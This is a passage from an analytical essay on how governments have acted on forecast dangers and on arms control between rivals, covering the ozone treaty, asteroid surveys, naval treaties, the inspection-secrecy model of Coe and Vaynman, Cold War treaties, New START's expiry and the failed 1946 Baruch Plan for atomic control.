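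| June 1990 | CFCs had caused the hole, and ozone was falling elsewhere too | A complete phase-out |

When governments agreed to binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer was already visibly damaged, but nobody had shown that the loss had made anyone ill. The treaty was therefore an act of foresight if harm means injury to people, but not if it includes damage to something they depend on.

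Some treaty was likely even without the ozone hole, but the hole probably made it stronger. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates set the hole aside because nobody had explained it, and relied on forecasts of a gradual worldwide loss. Those forecasts had become more worrying by 1986 because CFC production was growing again. Governments had also planned the talks before Farman and colleagues published their paper on the hole. But delegates read newspapers, and satellite pictures of the hole alarmed the public. The European Community, which had wanted only to limit production, gave way in 1987.

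The complete phase-out is a clearer case of action after damage, although it also became easier as companies developed substitutes. The 1987 treaty passes two of the four tests, reasons and effect, and partly passes on timing. It does poorly on cost, because the country that led the effort expected to gain much more than it paid. The treaty is good evidence that governments can act on a scientific forecast when acting is cheap. The damage also built up slowly and could be measured before it hurt many people, so governments had time to strengthen a treaty that was too weak at first.

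### Watching for asteroids

Governments have acted on the danger from asteroids without a comparable human disaster. An asteroid a kilometre across, large enough to cause a global catastrophe, hits the Earth perhaps once in 500,000 years. Few people worried about this until 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1989 a smaller asteroid passed within about 700,000 kilometres of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress then asked NASA to study the danger.

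In 1992, a NASA team proposed a network of six telescopes called the Spaceguard Survey, after a system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. In the novel, humanity builds Spaceguard only after an asteroid kills 600,000 people in Italy. The real network would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not fund it.

In July 1994 pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. While the pieces were still falling, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to have NASA plan a catalogue of the large asteroids that come near the Earth. In 1998 NASA promised to find 90 per cent of those at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late. None of the asteroids it found is expected to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2005 Congress set a harder target,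 to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but NASA had found less than half of them by then.

The comet showed that a focusing event need not be a disaster for the people who learn from it. It fits Shwom and Kopp's account well, because astronomers had already explained the danger and written a plan before it struck. But searching for asteroids is unusually easy to support, because one country can do it alone, no industry loses money and no rival gains an advantage. Even so, NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on it in 2009. The budget had grown tenfold by 2014, and much of that growth came before February 2013, when an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people.

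### A sample chosen in advance

Shwom and Kopp propose case studies of long-term risks that societies have dealt with. Like the catalogues of restraint, these could help explain how early action happens but not how often. Studying only disasters has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the successes. Suppose experts correctly warn of forty dangers and governments prevent twenty of them. A historian who looks only at the disasters will find twenty cases of governments acting too late and none of governments acting in time, and would still find no early action if governments had prevented thirty-nine.

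A better study would start from warnings made before anyone knew the outcome, for example by listing every hazard that national science academies described as serious in the 1970s. For each hazard, researchers would record how likely experts thought it was, what prevention would cost and who would pay. They would then find out whether effective action, a focusing event or serious harm came first. The sample would include warnings that came to nothing. The optimists would gain support if governments had often acted early even when prevention was expensive. If nearly every case of early action was cheap or followed a visible shock, the ozone treaty would be a poor guide to technologies that states badly want.

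False alarms would be a problem, but perhaps a smaller one than people expect. In a 2013 European Environment Agency report, researchers examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a harmless product or activity. They judged only four to be false alarms. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question.

Successful prevention can look like a false alarm. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might have misread the date, and little went wrong. Some countries spent far less and also had few serious failures. This suggests much of the work was unnecessary, but those countries were using software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

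## What arms races show about agreement between rivals

Governments could protect the ozone layer and search for asteroids without having to trust a military rival. Limiting weapons is harder, because a state that keeps its word may be vulnerable to one that doesn't. Rivals have often tried anyway, and a few of their agreements held for a decade or more.

### The Hague and the naval race

In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited the other powers to discuss halting the growth of armies and military budgets. Russia was behind Austria-Hungary in modern artillery and could hardly afford to catch up. At The Hague in 1899, its delegates proposed a five-year freeze on the size of armies. A German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that the number of soldiers was only one part of a country's strength. Under a freeze, for example, Russia could still have built railways towards the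 German border. The conference agreed only that limits were desirable.

The 1899 Hague Conference did ban some methods of fighting, which Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, lists as poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand in the body. These were rules for wartime, so nobody could see whether states would keep them until a war began. Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in 1915.

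At a second conference in 1907, Britain offered to exchange its shipbuilding plans in advance with any power that would do the same. Germany had already refused to discuss limits, which it suspected would preserve Britain's lead. The delegates spent less than half an hour on the subject and repeated the wish of the 1899 conference.

Britain imported much of its food and feared losing control of the sea. Germany wanted a fleet strong enough to deter Britain from fighting it. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to ask Germany to build fewer warships or build them more slowly. Britain was willing to discuss colonies and promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany was drawn into a war. British ministers feared this would let Germany defeat France and dominate Europe, while German leaders feared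 having to fight Britain, France and Russia together, and the talks failed.

Poor estimates of German shipbuilding made the race worse, though accurate ones would not have settled that dispute. In 1909 the Admiralty warned that Germany might have 17 of the latest large warships by the spring of 1912. Germany had nine by then, but the scare had led Britain to order eight more of its own in a single year. The race slowed after 1912 without an agreement, mainly because Germany needed the money for its army.

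### The Washington treaty

The naval powers did agree on limits after the First World War. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction, and named the ships that Britain and Japan should give up in return. The treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of such ships:

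| Country | Tons allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Japan's naval staff wanted 70 per cent of the American total, which they thought was the minimum needed to stop an American fleet from crossing the Pacific. Japan accepted 60 per cent after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. That made it harder for either country to fight a war near Japan, so Japan could defend itself with a smaller fleet. American codebreakers had also been reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60.

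Money was a major reason for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain was in debt, Congress was unwilling to pay for the ships that American admirals wanted, and the navy took about a third of Japan's budget. But governments still had to decide how to respond to the cost. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that his country could not afford a war with the United States and was safer with an agreement than with an unlimited arms race. Other Japanese admirals disagreed with him, though they faced the same budget.

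The powers then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered cruisers too. By then Japanese officers who resented the ratio were gaining influence. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and was free of its limits at the end of 1936. Some countries had cheated on the size of individual ships, but the system collapsed because Japan wanted to dominate East Asia and its leaders no longer thought the treaty served that aim.

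### How inspections can prevent a deal

The naval powers limited warships but never managed to limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the risk that inspectors would learn too much. They find the usual explanation, that states refuse to disarm because they fear cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

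In their model, state B could build new weapons and state A wants to prevent it:

1. Without a deal, B arms in order to get better terms in its disputes with A. If A has enough to lose, it arms in response or attacks.
2. A deal would save both states these costs, and A could use some of the saving to reward B for not arming.
3. B might take the reward and arm in secret, so A needs a good enough chance of catching it.
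4. If A's own spies and satellites provide that chance, B can keep its territory closed to inspectors.
5. Otherwise B has to admit inspectors, who may also discover where its forces are or how weak they are. If this helps A enough, A will do better by breaking the deal and attacking or arming.
6. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much, the states cannot make a deal, although both would prefer one to a race.

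The mathematics of B's temptation is fairly simple if we ignore the discounting of later payoffs. Secret arming costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth *G* more to B than being caught and punished. A has a probability τ of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The deal saves the two states *S* in total, which is the most that A can offer B and then take away. B can be made to keep its word if

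[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose *k* is 1, λ is 0.1, *G* is 50 and *S* is 10. Cheating then brings B an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Its expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 4 when τ is one third. If A's satellites would catch B only 20 per cent of the time, inspections have to raise the chance of detection to at least one third. A deal is possible if B can safely accept inspections with, say, a 70 per cent chance of detection, but not if anything above 30 per cent would expose B to attack.

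In the model, detection never has to be perfect, because B gains something from the deal and would risk losing it by cheating. If inspections revealed whether B was arming and nothing else, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But this result assumes that both states know what is at stake and can divide whatever they are disputing. In 1912, Britain and Germany could not agree on what Britain would do in a war, and inspections could not have resolved that disagreement.

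### Testing the model on Iraq and the interwar powers

Coe and Vaynman tested these predictions on three very different sets of negotiations, looking for evidence of what officials thought they could detect and what they were afraid to reveal.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 to end programmes that no longer existed. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal safety. Inspectors needed to visit his palaces, which were large enough to conceal a weapons programme, but a visit could also reveal how to kill him. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the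 regime's security. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Between the world wars, governments thought they could monitor battleships without inspections, because the ships were huge and took years to build. They could not easily tell a civilian aircraft factory from a military one, or count the trained men a country could call up. France therefore insisted on inspections for any agreement on land or air forces. Such inspections had worked in Germany after 1919, when the Allies carried them out. But British ministers worried in private that inspectors would find "the bareness of the cupboard", meaning stocks of war material so low that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The United States feared that inspections would let Japan learn about the defences of the Philippines.

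Officials who dislike an agreement can use the danger of spying as an excuse. The British evidence is convincing partly because it comes from internal papers, in which ministers admitted a weakness they were hiding from their allies. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases cannot show how often secrecy prevents a deal, though they cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

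### The test ban and the treaties of 1972

The third set of cases comes from the Cold War. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, but some underground tests looked like earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors. The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies and would accept no more than three.

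In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Exempting underground tests meant they didn't need inspectors. Scientists had persuaded much of the public that fallout was dangerous, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the leaders. Fallout dropped sharply after the treaty, but the arms race continued, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

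Rivals can find it easier to agree when a third country bears some of the burden. China was about to test its first bomb when its government called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve a monopoly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*. By the time China signed a ban on all tests in 1996, it had conducted 45, compared with 1,050 by the United States, so signing locked in its technical disadvantage, according to a commentary in Lawfare. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

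In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, a limit later reduced to one. An interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites.

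Argument had some influence on the ABM Treaty. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defence was plainly more moral than attack, but within a few years his government accepted limits on missile defences.

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) shows why McNamara's reasoning was plausible but not certain. Suppose a defence makes every enemy missile 10 per cent less effective, so that the enemy needs about 10 per cent more missiles to do the same damage. If the enemy responds to the higher cost by aiming for 5 per cent less damage, it will build about 4.5 per cent more missiles (1.10 × 0.95). If it aims for 15 per cent less damage, it will build 6.5 per cent fewer (1.10 × 0.85). The treaty made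 sense if each superpower was determined to be able to destroy the other at almost any cost, as both seemed to be.

Both sides also had self-interested motives. The US Senate had approved a defence system in 1969 by a single vote, so Nixon could not be sure of getting the money to build it. Soviet leaders feared American technology. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that the Nixon administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and its own advantage at the same time. The SALT freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead, and both sides went on to add thousands of warheads.

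Coe and Vaynman compare SALT with a similar freeze that the United States proposed in 1964. That proposal depended on inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately did not want either. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made SALT possible. Satellites are probably part of the explanation, but the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers by then. A freeze in 1964 would have left it with far fewer missiles than the United States.

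The 1987 treaty that abolished land-based intermediate-range missiles is a better test because it required inspections. Satellites could miss these missiles because they travelled on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", until its officials realised that Soviet inspectors could then visit American weapons plants. A Soviet factory also made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. American engineers designed a sensor that could tell the two apart as they left the factory without revealing how the permitted missile worked.

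Soviet leaders changed their minds as well. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the head of the general staff objected to inspections because they would reveal the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him because they decided that this would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. This is one of the clearest cases in which reasoning between and within rival governments made an agreement possible. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

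### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when a Kremlin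 spokesman said they were overdue.

Russian officials worry that the United States could quickly put stored warheads back on its missiles. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, quotes a Russian ambassador saying that Washington has confirmed it is ready to do so. The United States is concerned about China's growing arsenal as well as Russia's. China has refused three-way talks on cuts because it has far fewer weapons than the other two, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Inspections are also more dangerous for a country with a small arsenal, since an attacker who knew where all its missiles were might hope to destroy them.

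On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and proposed no limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a possible opening in President Xi's not repeating China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. President Trump said that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing to do". The three governments now agree, at least in public, that nobody can win a nuclear war, but they have agreed on this before without settling how many weapons each may keep.

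The Soviet Union wanted to change the world order, but it still signed arms control agreements that both sides found useful. This is evidence against *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025), which argues that meaningful agreement is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it. The 1930s support that argument, because no naval ratio could have satisfied a Japan bent on conquest.

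### Which races ended in cooperation

Downs and colleagues looked at how states can slow a race by acting alone, by tacit bargaining, in which each responds to what the other does, or by formal negotiation. Any of these can go wrong. A government may bluff about its strength, its intelligence may be poor, it may misread a friendly gesture, or it may fail to control its own armed forces. Their examples come from races that did not lead to war, and they cite a list of eight by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The last column below adds what happened around the end of each race:

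| Rivals | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France and Britain | 1840–1866 | France turned its attention to Prussia |
| France and Germany | 1874–1894 | France formed an alliance with Russia |
| Britain against France and Russia | 1884–1904 | Britain and France settled their colonial disputes; Japan defeated Russia |
| Argentina and Chile | 1890–1902 | A treaty limited their navies |
| Britain and Germany | 1898–1912 | Germany put its army first |
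| Britain and the United States | 1916–1930 | The Washington and London treaties |
| Japan and the United States | 1916–1922 | The Washington treaty |
| United States and Soviet Union | from 1946 | Treaties limited some weapons |

Negotiated limits ended three of the seven arms races that had finished by 1985, and the Washington treaty was involved in two of those three. Most of the others ended when a state found a new enemy or a new friend. Britain and Germany are on the list only because Huntington counts their race as over in 1912, two years before they went to war.

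Argentina and Chile reached an unusually successful agreement in 1902. They had been close to war over their border in the Andes, and both were short of money. They asked Britain to decide where the border ran, gave up the warships they had on order, and promised to give 18 months' notice before buying more. The agreement dealt with both the quarrel and the weapons, which Britain and Germany could not do in 1912. Japan and the United States dealt with part of their quarrel in 1922 by promising not to fortify certain Pacific islands.

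Rivals seem to reach agreements only when each side can accept the resulting balance and check it without exposing itself, and when the race is using up something they would rather keep, usually money. Reasoning has helped governments recognise such bargains and design the terms, as with the sensor at the Soviet factory, but it has seldom persuaded a state to give up a weapon it thought would bring victory. Trager goes further, writing that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". The Washington treaty is an exception, since the United States could have built the largest fleet in the world but settled for equality with Britain.

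### Races that never started

Any list of arms races leaves out rivals who held back early enough to avoid one, just as the record of technology mostly leaves out weapons that nobody built. The most expensive races are the ones that nobody managed to stop, so the share of military spending that Coe and Vaynman's cases cover is weak evidence of how often restraint works.

Antarctica is a likely example of an arms race that never happened. Seven countries claimed parts of it, some of the claims overlapped, and the Americans and Soviets both had bases there. In 1959 twelve governments signed a treaty, which still holds, to keep it free of military bases and weapons tests and to let one another inspect every station. The Soviet Union was rejecting such inspections at home, but accepted them in Antarctica because inspectors there would see nothing that mattered to its defence.

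Cases like this suggest that the record is too gloomy, but it is hard to say by how much. Most pairs of countries that never raced had no reason to, so they shouldn't count as successes. Even Antarctica had little military value in 1959. We would need cases in which rivals wanted the same new weapon, could have built it, and agreed not to before either had invested much. Governments had something close to that opportunity in 1946, when they discussed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy and only the United States had the bomb.

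## The failed plan to control atomic energy, 1945 to 1949

Five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, recommended making a direct offer to the Soviet Union to prevent an arms race. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he proposed that the United States stop making and improving atomic bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The United States would also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one unless they all agreed.

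Stimson accepted that this might let the Soviet Union build a bomb a little sooner. But he thought it riskier to keep negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", because Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious, build a bomb anyway, and perhaps never accept an agreement. He cared less about whether they took four years or twenty to build one than about whether they would be willing partners by then.

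Stimson had reasoned his way to this position. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that as late as July 1945 he wanted the Soviet Union to be made to liberalise before the United States would cooperate. By September he had decided this demand would only cause resentment. He was also about to retire, so he risked little by proposing something bold. When the cabinet discussed the idea, some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. A memorandum in the US State Department files points out that he had not suggested revealing how to make one. However, he had not explained how anyone would check that Soviet work had stopped.

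Truman did not make the offer. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet governments agreed in Moscow to refer the problem to a new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress). The commission had twelve members, and its discussions were the kind of international debate that Stimson had advised against.

### Why inspection was not enough

The US government needed a proposal for the commission, so a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants to write one. They were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three business executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, says that the consultants' views were far apart at first and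 that they expected only to list alternatives. After a month of visiting plants and questioning experts, they agreed on the essentials of a plan.

This is a good but narrow example of deliberation. All five were Americans, and Oppenheimer taught the others most of what they knew about atomic energy and then led the drafting of the report.

They began with the obvious idea, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and rejected it for several reasons:

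1. The work needed to produce atomic power is largely the same as the work needed to make a bomb. A country could do most of it legally and then break its promise.
2. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting. They could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.
3. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists. Americans would probably resent this as much as anyone.
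4. The job would consist mainly of looking for bad faith, so it would not attract people able enough to do it.
5. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat too.

Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments could still do safer work under licence, such as running certain power reactors. This would make inspection much simpler, because a government that secretly mined uranium would be breaking the rules whatever it meant to do with the ore.

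The authority would also do its own research, so that it understood the technology as well as anyone trying to cheat. It would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and could take over those on theirs.

Some of the technical assumptions were weak. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding a different form of the same element that would make it useless for bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse this, and other scientists soon criticised them for relying on it. They were right that nobody could start a chain reaction without uranium. But *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that by the 1950s prospectors had found much more uranium than expected, so controlling every mine would have become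 much harder.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the commission. Baruch kept the idea of an international authority but added punishments for violators. OSTI's *international control*, a history published by the US energy department, explains that the consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, with no country able to veto it, whereas in the UN Security Council the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each block a decision.

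Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed something quite different:

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The authority owns the mines and plants | The authority runs dangerous plants; private companies can mine and refine | Governments keep control |
| First step | The authority starts to take control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
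| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws; the Security Council veto remains |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, on a date to be decided | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Gromyko later said that critics had misunderstood the part about punishment. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a July 1946 report by the N.Z. Press Association, he told a private meeting that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union could still have vetoed sanctions against itself.

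Baruch treated the veto as the central issue, although it probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, without a Security Council vote. Baruch had told the public that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

### Who would give up what first

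The two governments also disagreed about the order of events, and this was harder to resolve. Under the American plan the Soviet Union would open up early and the United States would disarm last. Each step was dangerous for at least one of them:

| Step in the American plan | What the United States feared | What the Soviet Union feared |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing scientific knowledge | A Soviet bomb up to a year sooner | Very little |
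| Surveying uranium | Very little | Showing its rival where to attack and how far its own work had got |
| Handing over mines and plants | Losing its lead | An authority run by America's friends |
| Giving up the American bombs | A hidden Soviet bomb, and a large Soviet army with nothing to deter it | That the United States would stop before this step |

Soviet fears about the survey were reasonable. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In 1949 a military analyst, George Eliot, proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the Soviet Union, and a survey would have helped them.

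A small game shows why the order mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union moves first, by opening its territory or keeping it closed. If it opens up, the United States then decides whether to give up its bombs. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better:

| Outcome | Soviet payoff | American payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union stays closed, and both build bombs | 2 | 2 |
| The Soviet Union opens up, and the United States gives up its bombs | 3 | 3 |
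| The Soviet Union opens up, and the United States keeps its bombs | 1 | 4 |

Once the Soviet Union has opened up, the United States gets a payoff of 4 if it keeps its bombs and 3 if it gives them up. Soviet leaders who expect this will keep their country closed. Each country then gets 2 instead of the 3 it could have had.

Under Gromyko's order, the United States destroys its bombs first. The Soviet Union can then accept inspectors, for a payoff of 3, or build bombs in secret, for a payoff of 4. American leaders who expect the Soviet Union to build in secret will keep their bombs. Each government had proposed an order in which the other took the main risk.

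Trust could solve the problem. Let *q* be the probability that Soviet leaders assign to the United States keeping its promise. Opening up is then worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* to them. Staying closed is worth 2, so opening up is better if *q* is more than one half. But if they expect to have their own bomb soon, staying closed may be worth 2.6, and *q* has to exceed 0.8. If staying closed is worth 3 or more, opening up is no better even if they are certain that the United States will keep its promise.

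Wallace made much the same point to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". In their report, the consultants similarly reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic ...". The government had published the report, so Soviet officials could read that too.

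Negotiators can sometimes reduce this kind of risk by dividing an exchange into small steps that the two sides take in turn. The consultants left most of the schedule to negotiation, so governments could try this. But some steps were hard to divide. If the Soviet Union had handed over a map of its plants and the talks had then collapsed, American bombers could still have used the map. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and starting to hand them over might have revealed how few it had.

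### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

By the middle of 1946 neither government expected much from the talks, and both used them for propaganda. But the Soviet position changed that autumn, at least in public. On 12 October the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that their country looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

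The two sides still did not agree, because the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council.

Delegates kept talking for almost three years. In November 1948 the Soviet delegation received instructions on a proposal to give each country a quota for atomic production. Moscow still considered quotas useless unless governments banned atomic weapons first, according to a summary in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected, and the talks ended that November. By 1959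 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads between them.

### Weak support, secrecy and muddle

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the idea of international control of atomic energy got as far as it did. Governments had never seriously considered such intrusive control of any other weapon. They did so in 1946 because the bomb frightened people, a terrible war had just ended, governments were already setting up new international institutions, and atomic scientists campaigned hard for control.

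Support for international control was broad but fragile, and some of it was cynical. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic policy. Some officials backed negotiations because the idea was popular and they expected to blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. Baruch seems to have preferred no agreement to any real compromise, since the United States would keep its lead if there was no agreement. The public was also inconsistent. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway.

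Secrecy made the debate worse. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Few people could question his estimate because it depended partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior government science advisers, had written in 1944 that another country might catch up in four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly. Groves's estimate affected the negotiations because a government that expects a twenty-year lead has less reason to make concessions than one that expects a four-year lead.

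Officials did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196, many times the number that existed. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were.

Nobody was clearly in charge of policy. Bush complained in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, but soon regretted it. Baruch brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy, and he rewrote the consultants' plan partly because he refused to be anyone's "messenger boy".

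### Three explanations for the failure

Many historians think that Stalin would have rejected any plan. He started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway examines telegrams from Stalin's personal files and concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. If Stalin would have rejected any plan, then staying closed was worth at least 3 to him in the game.

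The evidence is good but not conclusive. A government that hoped for an agreement might still have built a bomb in case the talks failed, just as the United States went on making bombs while it negotiated. The telegrams are mostly about how to present the Soviet position, so they reveal little about what terms Stalin might have accepted. Gromyko was speaking long afterwards, and he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either, so the refusal seems to have been at least partly a response to distrust.

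Other people blame Baruch's terms. According to Summerscales, Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the original Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected the Baruch Plan at once. Even Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, thought the terms were one-sided. But when *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, first attacked the plan in detail, it asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. The consultants had allowed that too. Skobel'tsyn also expected any international authority to be American in practice, and removing Baruch's punishments would not have answered that objection. Better terms might have raised *q*, but probably not by enough.

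Domestic politics explains more about why the United States offered those terms. In February 1946, news reports about Soviet spies turned many Americans against sharing anything. Byrnes had already offended powerful members of Congress by leaving them out of his diplomacy, and Truman needed someone they would accept. But Truman also lost interest in international control because of Soviet behaviour abroad, especially towards Turkey. A president with more freedom at home might have made a better offer in 1945, but would have had similar doubts by the summer of 1946.

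Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, and that better policymaking alone would not have saved it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as two equally armed superpowers or a Soviet Union content with a junior role. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

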